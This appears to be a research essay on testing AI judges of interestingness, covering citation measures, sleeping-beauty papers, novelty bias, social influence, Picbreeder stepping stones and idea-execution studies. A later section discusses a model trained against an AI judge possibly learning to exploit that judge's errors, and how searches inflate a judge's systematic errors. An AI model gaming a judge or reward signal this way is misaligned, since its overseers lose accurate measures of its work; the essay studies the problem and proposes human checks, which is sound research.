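| Computed features of the result | 0.569 |
| The judge's score | 0.591 |
| Whether the introduction states it, and whether it is a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma | 0.625 |
| All of these together | about 0.65 |

The judge did worse than a simple rule based on how the authors had presented their results, although adding the judge to that rule improved it slightly. The cited papers are years older than the judge, so leakage is possible, and Gangloff's check on newer papers did not cover later citations.

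Attention is an imperfect measure of how interesting a result is. It depends partly on authors' reputations, as it does for whole papers, and many papers may cite a dull technical lemma because their proofs need it. The kinds of results that people name also vary between libraries. In Metamath, another library of checked proofs, most named results that do not carry a person's name are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. A formula fitted to Mathlib tended to rank these named results below other results, with an AUC of 0.42.

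Mathematicians are also interested in more than theorems. Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, examined 4,423 uses of "interesting" and 6,501 of "important" in 5,087 mathematics preprints. Mathematicians applied the words to many kinds of things besides definitions, theorems and proofs.

### Open problems and the meaning of a solution

Gangloff's tests concern results that already have proofs. Open problems are harder to test because their histories are less complete. *Virtues of Priority* (2020) observes that a conjecture can guide mathematicians for centuries, but one that turns out to be false can disappear from the record. A collection of famous problems therefore leaves out many that once looked equally promising. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, says it has no concrete proposals for measuring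 whether AI can produce interesting conjectures.

A retrospective test could start with complete lists of problems from a past date, including those people later forgot. The judge would compare matched problems, as in the tests on papers, and its choices would be checked against the number of papers about each problem. However, people may write many papers about a problem simply because nobody can solve it, and few about one that is solved within a month. Researchers should therefore also count later papers that apply the methods from a solution to other questions.

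The solution of a famous problem does not prove that the problem was interesting. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

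第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the declaration's reasoning. Solving a major problem has usually meant finding a new idea or method. Mathematicians then explained and simplified it, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it. The medallists warn that companies that optimize for the number of solved problems may produce true-or-false answers without that understanding.

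Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He thinks a community can learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

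Both positions imply that a solution alone is weak evidence of interest. It shows that someone could solve the problem, and a judge trained to predict solutions could learn to prefer easy problems. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* illustrate the difference between solvability and interest. An earlier project had asked Google's Gemini to select 500 that were interesting but not famous, and the project's system resolved 44 problems. *OEIS Open* notes that most of its conjectures have probably received little attention.

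Older records reflect a link between solutions and understanding, which AI may also have weakened. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its potential. A judge that does well on problems from before this change may do worse on newer ones, so researchers should report results for the two groups separately.

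## What later influence leaves out

A test against later influence assumes that a good judge would have given a low rating to any paper that received few citations. That assumption is wrong if the people who would value the paper had not yet read it, or if a competing paper drew more attention by chance. The test also can't cover ideas that nobody pursued, and it becomes circular once the judge influences what people read.

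### Papers that wait decades for readers

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers with at least one citation. On a graph of each paper's yearly citations, they drew a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. They then added up how far the actual citations fell below that line:

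B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from publication to the peak year.

c_t is the number of citations in year *t*, and ℓ_t is the height of the line. Dividing by c_t gives more weight to quiet years. A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year has a B of 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it receives 10, has a B of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, which would put it in the top 1%.

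The most extreme cases include some well-known work:

| Subject of the paper | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, a method for summarizing data | 1901 | 2002 |
| The Wilson interval, which shows the uncertainty of a percentage | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paradox in quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |
| A way of making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

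A judge that picked any of these papers as interesting at publication would have looked wrong for decades. The readers who eventually valued them often worked in other fields. For about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

The usual objection is that delayed recognition is too rare to matter. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes it as more or less rare, and notes that well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports van Raan's 2004 finding that a paper's chance of waking falls rapidly the longer it has slept deeply. Ke and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of papers are already past their peak, with yearly citations down sharply. When they call sleeping beauties "not exceptional",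 they mean that delay varies continuously, with no clear line between these papers and ordinary ones.

The reply is right about most papers, but it is less reassuring for a search for exceptional ones. The count also includes only papers that have already received their delayed recognition. The full database held 35 million papers, so about 36% had no citations, and nobody knows which of those will be recognized later.

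The delay also depends on who is citing. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B separately for citations from papers and from patents, using about 853,000 papers. The two values had a rank correlation of only 0.09, so papers that inventors discovered late were hardly more likely than others to have been discovered late by scientists.

### Novel papers and short citation windows

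Delay would matter less if it affected all kinds of papers equally. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that it affects novel papers more. They studied 661,643 articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair of journals counted for more if the two had little in common:

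novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals), summed over the new pairs.

Two journals have a high similarity if other papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. One paper in the study showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts in the body. It cited both *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. These journals had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty. The paper's nine new pairs gave it a total novelty of 6.89.

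About 89% of papers contained no new pair. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel and the other papers with a new pair moderately novel. For each group, they compared a paper's odds of being among the 1% most cited in its field with the odds for papers without a new pair. They controlled for field, the number of authors and references, and international collaboration.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
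|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower odds | 24% lower odds |
| 3 | No clear difference | 10% lower odds |
| 5 | 17% higher odds | No clear difference |
| 10 | 43% higher odds | 9% higher odds |
| 15 | 57% higher odds | 13% higher odds |

Measuring influence over three years hides the advantage of highly novel papers and puts moderately novel ones at a disadvantage. The newest papers in SciJudgeBench had been out for only 7 to 19 months, when even highly novel papers are at a disadvantage. A judge could become more accurate on such a test by rating novel papers lower.

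After 15 years, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage within their own field. A test that counts only citations from a paper's own field would miss the advantage in other fields, however many years of citations it covered.

Novel papers are also riskier. Compared with papers without a new pair, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the top tenth of their field rather than the middle, and 15% higher odds of being in the bottom tenth. Every such failure counts as an error in pairwise accuracy. An open-ended search can succeed despite many failures if a few of its choices lead to important discoveries, so a judge that suits the search may have low pairwise accuracy.

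Wang and colleagues measured novelty by new journal pairs, which miss other kinds of novelty, such as a new instrument or an unexpected observation. They also counted a pair only if another paper used it again within three years, which brings some hindsight into the measure, although their results held without this rule. The effect is small in absolute terms, since 57% higher odds would raise a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% from 1% to about 1.6%.

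A longer citation window reduces the bias but makes leakage harder to avoid, since a paper with 15 years of citations is older than any current language model.

### Luck and imitation

People often choose what others have already chosen, so small early differences in popularity can grow. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much this affects a song's success. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants chose which songs to hear. After listening to a song, they rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

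Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers measured each song's quality by its popularity in this independent group. They randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All worlds had the same songs, and every song started with no downloads.

The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The researchers repeatedly split the independent participants at random to find out how much two groups would differ without imitation. The eight worlds differed more than these halves did. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few popular songs in every world than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely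 did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

These results imply a limit for any judge of quality. Suppose a song's success in one world is the sum of two parts:

success = effect of quality + luck.

If luck is independent from world to world, the limit is calculated like the noise ceiling for ratings. When success in two worlds correlates at *r*, even a judge that measured the effect of quality perfectly could correlate with success in one world at no more than √r. The table converts some illustrative values into pairwise accuracy, using a normal approximation.

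| Correlation between two histories | Highest correlation with one history | Highest pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |

*r* is unknown for papers, so an accuracy of 70% could be close to the limit or far below it. A judge can also exceed the limit by predicting which papers will be lucky, for example by recognizing famous authors whose papers people read first. That extra accuracy would not be evidence that the judge can recognize interesting work.

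Testing only pairs with a wide citation gap does not fully solve this problem, because imitation widens gaps too. In the music experiment, the market shares of the best songs were the least predictable, so the size of a hit was a particularly poor guide to its quality.

Scientists may be harder to sway than the teenagers who chose songs in Salganik and colleagues' experiment. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how imitation could correct itself. If enough people pick the better option over the popular one, others have a reason to follow them, and the better option may eventually take the lead. This requires people to examine the less popular option, and it takes time, which is another reason to distrust early citations. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and critics play a part,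 than in their experiment.

### Ideas that nobody pursued

Most research ideas never become papers, so they have no record of reception and a retrospective test can't include them. A judge in an open-ended search must assess all kinds of ideas, including those people would have ignored.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas and pursue 100 of them, all suited to their field's established methods. In the invented example below, the judge has learned which features predict success among such ideas, but those features don't predict success among other kinds of ideas.

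| | Pursued ideas | Other ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 |
| Would succeed if someone carried them out | 50 | 90 |
| Successes that the judge approves | 45 | 18 |
| Failures that the judge approves | 10 | 162 |
| Share of approved ideas that would succeed | 82% | 10% |

The judge gives the right verdict on 85 of the 100 pursued ideas. Among the 900 that were not pursued, it approves 20% of those that would have succeeded and 20% of those that would have failed. The ideas it approves from this group would therefore succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as ideas chosen from it at random. A retrospective test would measure only the 85% accuracy, because the other 900 ideas have no outcomes.

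Reviewers and journals probably don't treat novel ideas neutrally. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor, a measure of average recent citations, about 17% lower than that of comparable papers. They also cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. The ideas without outcomes may therefore include many of the unusual ones that an open-ended search is meant to explore.

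Selection matters less if the judge will see only ideas like those people already pursue. Researchers can check this by comparing the topics and methods of the generated ideas with those of the test papers, but ideas on similar topics may still differ in their chances of success.

### When the judge causes the citations

A judge's predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. If a research tool uses the judge to recommend papers, its recommendations influence readers the way download counts influenced listeners in the music experiment. More people read the recommended papers, some cite them, and the citations then seem to confirm the judge's predictions.

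Even a judge that recommends papers at random can look skilled, because its recommendations can bring those papers more readers. If a recommendation raises a paper's citations by half a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a recommended paper will have more citations than an unrecommended one in about 64% of pairs.

A judge's biases could spread in the same way. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that language-model reviewers focused too much on technical validity and gave novelty less weight than expert reviewers did. If researchers relied on such a judge to choose what to read, sound but familiar papers would be cited more often and unusual ones less often.

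One safeguard is to have the judge score every paper but hide a random share of the scores from readers. The judge's accuracy on papers with hidden scores then measures how well it predicts, and any extra accuracy on the others measures how much it influences the outcome. In the example above, accuracy would be 64% with the recommendations visible and 50% with them hidden. Papers that gathered their citations before such tools existed do not have this problem.

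In open-ended search, an artifact that the judge rejects can't have any descendants, so counting descendants as a measure of influence would always favor the judge's own choices. To get a fair comparison, researchers can store a random sample of rejected artifacts and let the search build on those too.

### Carrying out ideas whoever proposed them

Having someone carry out an idea is the most direct way to learn what it is worth. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out human and AI proposals from their earlier study. The AI proposals came from an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models.

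Participants named the topics they preferred and then received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a human or an AI had produced it. Random assignment kept them from choosing the ideas that looked best. The 43 who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. They had three months, worked for an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the main method.

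Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table compares the average scores for the same ideas before and after execution, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
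| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. In excitement, the AI ideas led by 1.25 points before execution and trailed by 0.59 points afterwards, although with 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance.

Chance in which ideas were assigned probably explains only a small part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The AI ideas that participants carried out had first scored at most about half a point above the average for AI ideas in the earlier study, but their overall score fell by almost two points.

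Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work. Once they had results, they could see weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some proposals had also promised more than the participants could deliver. One AI-generated idea excited reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The participant replaced this study with automatic scoring by a language model, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Participants made the same kind of substitution for six AI-generated ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

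### What this means for ratings of unexecuted ideas

A judge that perfectly matched the original ratings would have preferred the AI ideas, but the ratings no longer favored those ideas once they had been carried out. A judge's agreement with experts about proposals is therefore weak evidence that it can find ideas that will lead to good research, especially when it compares ideas from different sources.

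The evidence is less clear when human and AI ideas are considered separately. Excitement scores before and after execution correlated at 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas. The noise ceiling for the original scores was only about 0.45. If single reviews of the finished papers were about as reliable as those at NeurIPS, the noise ceiling for their averages would be about 0.77. Rating noise would then limit the correlation to about 0.45 × 0.77 = 0.35, even if the reviewers' shared opinion of an idea perfectly predicted their shared opinion of the finished paper.

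The 95% interval for the correlation among human ideas runs from −0.27 to 0.60, which includes 0.35. For AI ideas it runs from −0.64 to 0.09, which suggests that excitement about those proposals carried over poorly. But the AI correlation was the most extreme of the eight that Si and colleagues calculated by the same method, so chance may have exaggerated it.

An idea can be interesting even if the experiment testing it fails, because the failure can reveal something worth following up. The excitement score after execution depends on the results as well as the idea, so researchers could separately ask reviewers of the finished papers whether the idea deserves further work.

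### The cost and limits of execution

Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. This comes to about $123,000, or roughly $2,900 per idea, excluding compute. If a judge picks the better of two executed ideas 60% of the time, its scores correlate at about 0.3 with the results. A study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, which would cost about $250,000 at the same rates.

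Coding agents have improved greatly since the study and could make executing ideas much less work. Researchers would still have to check whether a poor result came from the idea or from the agent's mistakes. Si and colleagues also suggest training models on published results to predict an idea's success. That would take even less work, but it would bring back the selection problem, because published results come from ideas that someone chose to pursue.

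Despite random assignment, participants spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. The extra time may have helped the human ideas a little, although reviewers rated the code equally good and the papers about equally faithful to the original plans. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The study covered only projects that one person could complete in three months, so it provides little evidence about ideas that need years of work or expensive equipment. It used reviews to measure outcomes, and these are available much sooner than citations but do not show whether anyone later built on the work.

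### Where citations are still useful

Citations are the right standard for predicting citations, for example to help a library choose which journals to buy. For interestingness, they are more useful for identifying bad judges than for confirming good ones. In the music experiment, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. So there is good reason to reject a judge that usually ranks papers researchers have used for 15 years below uncited papers from the same field.

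Heavy use over many years is stronger evidence that a paper is interesting than a lack of citations is evidence that it is not. Researchers can therefore measure how many influential papers a judge finds, without counting its choices of uncited papers as right or wrong. They still need to limit how many papers the judge may choose, since a judge that chose every paper would find all the influential ones.

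Averages over many papers are more trustworthy than comparisons of single pairs. If luck is independent from paper to paper, it affects the average of 100 papers only a tenth as much as it affects one paper. Researchers can compare the average long-term citations of a judge's top 100 papers with those of 100 random papers from the same field and year. Averaging does not remove the effects of delay, selection or famous authors, because these affect many papers in the same direction.

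Two judges can also be compared on the same papers, so that chance events in those papers' later influence are the same for both. The comparison should report results for highly novel papers separately and count citations from other fields. Otherwise, it may favor the judge that prefers familiar work. Even then, the judge that scores higher may only be better at predicting popularity. In the SciMuse study, researchers were, if anything, slightly less interested in ideas with high predicted citations.

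## Testing the judge on artifacts unlike those it was checked on

An open-ended search moves away from its starting material, so a judge that researchers checked on contest problems or published papers will spend much of a long run scoring artifacts unlike those. Human ratings, agreement between raters and later influence are all less reliable for such artifacts, so researchers can no longer use one to make up for the weaknesses of another.

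### Why every standard weakens

A search that began with ordinary board games may start to produce games with a kind of rule nobody has played with before. Raters can't easily tell whether such a game is deep or merely confusing. Experts help less than usual, because the kind of game is too new for anyone to have specialized in it.

Agreement also becomes harder to interpret. People who can't judge an artifact's substance may all rely on the same conventional signs, such as a tidy statement or familiar vocabulary. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, with 0.1 from a shared sense of what is interesting and 0.2 from a shared liking for familiar forms. A judge that detected only interest would correlate at 0.55 with the average of 20 raters, while one that detected only familiar forms would correlate at 0.77. The usual reliability formulas count both parts as shared opinion, so they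 would not reveal how much of the agreement came from familiar forms.

A novel artifact also has no later influence to measure, and testing the judge on papers that were unusual when they appeared brings back the problem of leakage.

### The stepping-stone argument

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who also worked on OMNI, argue in a book that missing data is only part of the difficulty. A stepping stone is an artifact that makes a later discovery possible, and it often looks nothing like that discovery. The review *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of vacuum tubes, which were an important step toward the first computer, although someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would probably not have started with them. Matuschak's notes on the book, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, summarize its claim that nobody can identify good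 stepping stones in advance. Stanley and Lehman recommend pursuing whatever is novel or interesting instead.

Their main example is Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007 and lets people breed pictures. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains, a user chooses the most appealing of 15 images, and the program produces a new generation from them by randomly altering the small network of mathematical functions that draws each one. Users can publish the result, and others can continue from it.

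Stanley was breeding pictures of alien faces when he noticed that the eyes of one had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon bred it into a picture of a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this surprise gave him the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that selects whatever differs most from earlier results. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he told UCF, the university where he worked on Picbreeder.

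Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search could reach such pictures when they were set as targets. They used Picbreeder's algorithm but replaced the user with a formula that scored each image by its similarity to the target. The targets were six images that people had already bred on the site. Each run had up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

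| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder's Skull image evolved from images that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users kept those images because they liked them, but a formula that rewards similarity to a skull would have discarded them. A judge that scores artifacts by resemblance to past successes could make the same mistake.

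The experiment does not show that promise is impossible to recognize. Similarity to a target is only one way to predict what an image could become, and an experienced user might have seen potential in the dish. The runs also had a much harder task than Picbreeder's users. They had to reach the Skull, which was chosen as a target after users had found it, while the users could arrive at any of the many images people would like. Woolley and Stanley suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement is regularly producing interesting images.

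### Whether people can pick promising directions

One reply to Stanley and Lehman is that people can choose promising directions better than chance, even if they can't foresee where those directions lead. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) provide some evidence in *Picbreeder*. They classed 763 of the more than 7,500 images on the Picbreeder site as top-rated, meaning that at least three users had rated them and their average rating was 3.0 or higher. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all images.

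However, the front page displayed top-rated images, so more people saw them. An average of 1.09 users continued from each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for all images. The number of top-rated children per continuing user was nearly the same, at 0.34 for top-rated images and 0.33 for all images. This ratio is rough, since one user can create several children, but it suggests that top-rated images had more top-rated children because more users continued from them, not because each attempt was more likely to succeed. Users may have continued from these images because they saw potential in them or only because the site displayed them.

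Because each image has at most one parent, 0.37 also means that 37% of top-rated images had a top-rated parent. The other 63% had a lower-rated parent or were started from scratch. A search that kept only top-rated images would have lost many of these. Picbreeder reduced this risk by keeping every published image and showing eight random ones each time the front page loaded.

Keeping everything is not a full solution either, because novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead anywhere useful, as Miikkulainen (2017) notes in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*. He assumes that stepping stones are most likely to be better than similar solutions in at least one respect, so his method preserves solutions that are. It outperformed existing methods in domains that contained useful stepping stones. A judge could apply the same idea by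 keeping an artifact that is outstanding in one way even if its overall score is average.

### Whether a judge's fit carries over to model-written problems

*A Matter of Interest* directly tests whether judges that fit people's ratings of familiar artifacts also fit their ratings of new ones. After the study of contest problems, the researchers asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 to write 90 interesting competition problems, and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants gave 360 ratings to problems from this set without knowing that models had written them. On a map of text similarity, the model-written problems mostly clustered separately from human-written ones, though they are not radically new.

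The models that best matched people's ratings of human-written problems did not match them better on generated ones. The correlation between a model's fit on the two sets was −0.45 (p = 0.165). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation with people's ratings of generated problems, at 0.34 (p = 0.109). On the human-written problems, the models' correlations ranged from about 0.69 to 0.88, although the control problems probably inflated those figures.

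The p-values imply that the researchers compared 11 models on 24 problems, so both results are uncertain:

- The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.45 runs from −0.83 to 0.21. This seems to rule out a strong positive link, but 24 problems measure each model's fit so roughly that they could hide one. Several models also come from the same family, so they are not 11 independent cases.
- The interval for the best model's 0.34 runs from −0.08 to 0.65. It may share none of people's taste in these problems or a good deal of it. As the best of 11, its score is probably also too high.

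The study shows that researchers can't assume a judge's fit on familiar artifacts carries over to unfamiliar ones, though that fit may still be useful. The paper gives no noise ceiling for the generated problems, but the published averages and intervals for the highest- and lowest-rated ones suggest a ceiling of very roughly 0.8, so noisy ratings alone probably don't explain the poor fit.

Human ratings need care too, as one of Mistral's problems shows. The task is to find the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*, with both defined by equations. People gave the problem an average of 75.3 out of 100, the second-highest rating in its batch. But the equations as printed give *d* = 11.4 and *i* = 3, so there is no ordinary whole-number remainder. Researchers should check validity separately and give raters enough time to work through unfamiliar artifacts.

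### What is surprising changes during a run

A rating can also become outdated when the search later finds something similar. AUTODISCOVERY measures surprise against a model's initial beliefs, as though it had made no earlier discoveries. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, tested whether experts' beliefs change as findings accumulate.

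Experts in neuroscience and social science received about 50 of the system's hypotheses in each field. Each hypothesis came with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. This evidence changed the neuroscientists' beliefs in 48% of cases and the social scientists' in 52%.

Some of the system's surprising discoveries were less surprising than they seemed. Experts judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 such discoveries in neuroscience (30%, 95% interval 18% to 44%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%, 95% interval 13% to 42%). The paper does not yet report how many experts took part or how closely they agreed.

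Agarwal and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed. Under this method, a result counts as surprising only if

|belief after the result − belief given earlier findings| ≥ 0.3.

Suppose the model's belief in a hypothesis is 0.3 without any evidence, 0.7 after it reads the earlier findings and 0.8 after the test. The surprise is 0.5 when measured from the initial belief, which is enough to count, but only 0.1 when measured from the updated belief, which is not.

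In runs of 200 hypotheses, the updated beliefs reduced the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3. This is a net figure, because earlier findings also made some previously unsurprising results surprising.

Using updated beliefs as the reward did not by itself increase the number of findings that remained surprising. The number rose by 31% when the researchers also filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings had largely answered, favored hypotheses unlike earlier ones and removed near-duplicates. However, they measured surprise using GPT-5-mini's own beliefs, so experts might not find the same improvement.

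OMNI and OMNI-EPIC show their judges earlier artifacts, so the judges' assessments can change during a run, but human ratings collected beforehand stay fixed. People might rate a puzzle 6 out of 7 at the start and 3 after seeing forty variations. Raters should therefore see the same earlier artifacts as the judge.

### How a search collects its judge's errors

When a search keeps only the highest-scoring artifacts, even random errors tend to inflate the scores it keeps. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an artifact's true interest and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the score correlates at 0.6 with true interest. On average, error then accounts for 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. The highest-scoring artifact out of 1,000 would still be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in true interest, but its score would greatly overstate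 that interest.

The judge would also be worse at ranking the artifacts that matter most. Among the 10% with the highest scores, the correlation between score and interest would fall from 0.6 to about 0.29.

Systematic errors do more damage because later artifacts can inherit and exaggerate whatever the judge overrates. If the judge overrates exotic vocabulary, each generation can use more of it, and scores then keep rising even if people stop finding the results more interesting.

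Scientific Thinker, by Tong and colleagues, is a model trained to write research ideas that a judge will prefer. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, it writes several follow-up ideas. A small version of Scientific Judge compares each idea with all the others, and the reward is the share of comparisons the idea wins:

reward = wins / (G − 1),

where *G* is the number of ideas. In a group of eight, an idea that wins six of its seven comparisons earns 0.86.

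The researchers evaluated the trained model on 200 papers by comparing its ideas with those of the same model before training. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had more potential impact. The trained 30B version's ideas won 81.5% of the time. They won 83.0% of the time on another 200 papers, which were published after the training papers.

When the model learned from a judge that had no training on citations, its ideas still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time, so most of the lead over 50% did not require that training. Training the model may have improved its ideas or taught it to write in a way that language models generally favor.

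We can't tell from the votes which of these explanations is right, because no person rated the ideas or carried them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models. The models that voted had predicted citations well for published papers, but that doesn't show they can judge ideas written to be rated highly by another model. In RQ-Bench, two judges agreed with each other fairly well but didn't predict experts' choices.

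Researchers could have experts compare 200 pairs of ideas without knowing which model wrote each one. If the experts chose the trained model's idea 60% of the time, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 67%, which would show a real but smaller gain. Repeating the comparison at several stages of training would be more useful, because if the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' preference for the trained model's ideas leveled off or fell, the model would probably be exploiting the judge's errors.

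### Tests with known answers

Researchers can find some of a judge's errors without human ratings. They change an artifact in a way that should clearly raise or lower its score, then check whether the score moves in the right direction. Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten novelty metrics this way in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*.

The study used 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research and a pool of earlier papers for comparison. A paper's novelty score should fall if the pool contains more of the paper's content or comes from a later period, and rise if the pool becomes less relevant.

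The table shows how often three of the systems responded correctly. The first measures the distance from a paper's embedding to its nearest neighbor in the pool. The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the literature before deciding whether an idea is novel. RAG-Novelty gives a language model information about related papers and prompts it for a rating.

| Change that should affect the score | Nearest-neighbor distance | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
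|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of its claims among other papers | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Use a pool from a distant field | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| Use papers published later instead of the newest earlier ones | 42% | 40% | 17% |

An unchanged score counts as a failure. RAG-Novelty gives whole-number ratings, and these often did not move at all.

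RAG-Novelty had looked like the best of the systems when Liu and Zhai compared them with human reviewers. They selected 200 conference papers that reviewers agreed were especially high or low in technical novelty, and RAG-Novelty's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores. The correlation was still 0.68 when they swapped in related-paper information meant for a different paper. The correlation disappeared when they considered only accepted papers.

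In this sample, papers with high novelty scores were nearly always accepted and those with low scores nearly always rejected. RAG-Novelty therefore seems to have matched reviewers mainly by identifying high-quality papers, so its agreement with them did not show that it could identify novelty. Shared convention could similarly lead an interestingness judge to agree with people without being able to identify what is interesting.

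Passing these tests isn't enough either. A meaningless string of words could be far from every paper in a pool and receive a high novelty score. The tests also use artificial changes. In 197 real cases where a reviewer had named an earlier paper that undermined a submission's novelty, adding that paper to the pool lowered the nearest-neighbor score only 25% of the time.

Researchers could test an interestingness judge similarly by adding a copy of a puzzle to the archive, rewording the puzzle, or removing a rule that makes it solvable. The judge's correct answer depends on the search, because a rewording such as "gather wood" was a new task for OMNI's agent.

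### A sampling plan

Suppose a search has generated 20,000 puzzles, and the judge kept 1,000 of the last 4,000 and rejected the rest. Researchers want to know whether the judge still works on these 4,000, and whether it does worse on the most unfamiliar ones.

1. Measure each late puzzle's distance from the nearest puzzle in the set used to check the judge originally. Divide the late puzzles into a near half and a far half. Embeddings can measure distance, but people should check a sample, since a new idea can use familiar words.
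2. In each half, make 300 random pairs of one kept and one rejected puzzle, using each puzzle only once.
3. Have one person per pair try both puzzles, look at the relevant earlier ones and choose which better deserves further development. Divide the pairs among many raters, and do not tell them what the judge chose.
4. Send every pair on which this rater and the judge disagree to five new raters. Do the same with a random third of the pairs on which they agree.
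5. After a month, give the first raters 100 pairs from each half again as hidden repeats.
6. Run tests with known answers on another 100 late puzzles.

Step 4 concentrates on pairs where the judge and the first rater disagree, because these show which of the two better predicts other people's choices. When the two agree, they are right or wrong together. The agreed pairs are still needed to estimate accuracy, but only a third of them go to new raters, so each one that does must count three times.

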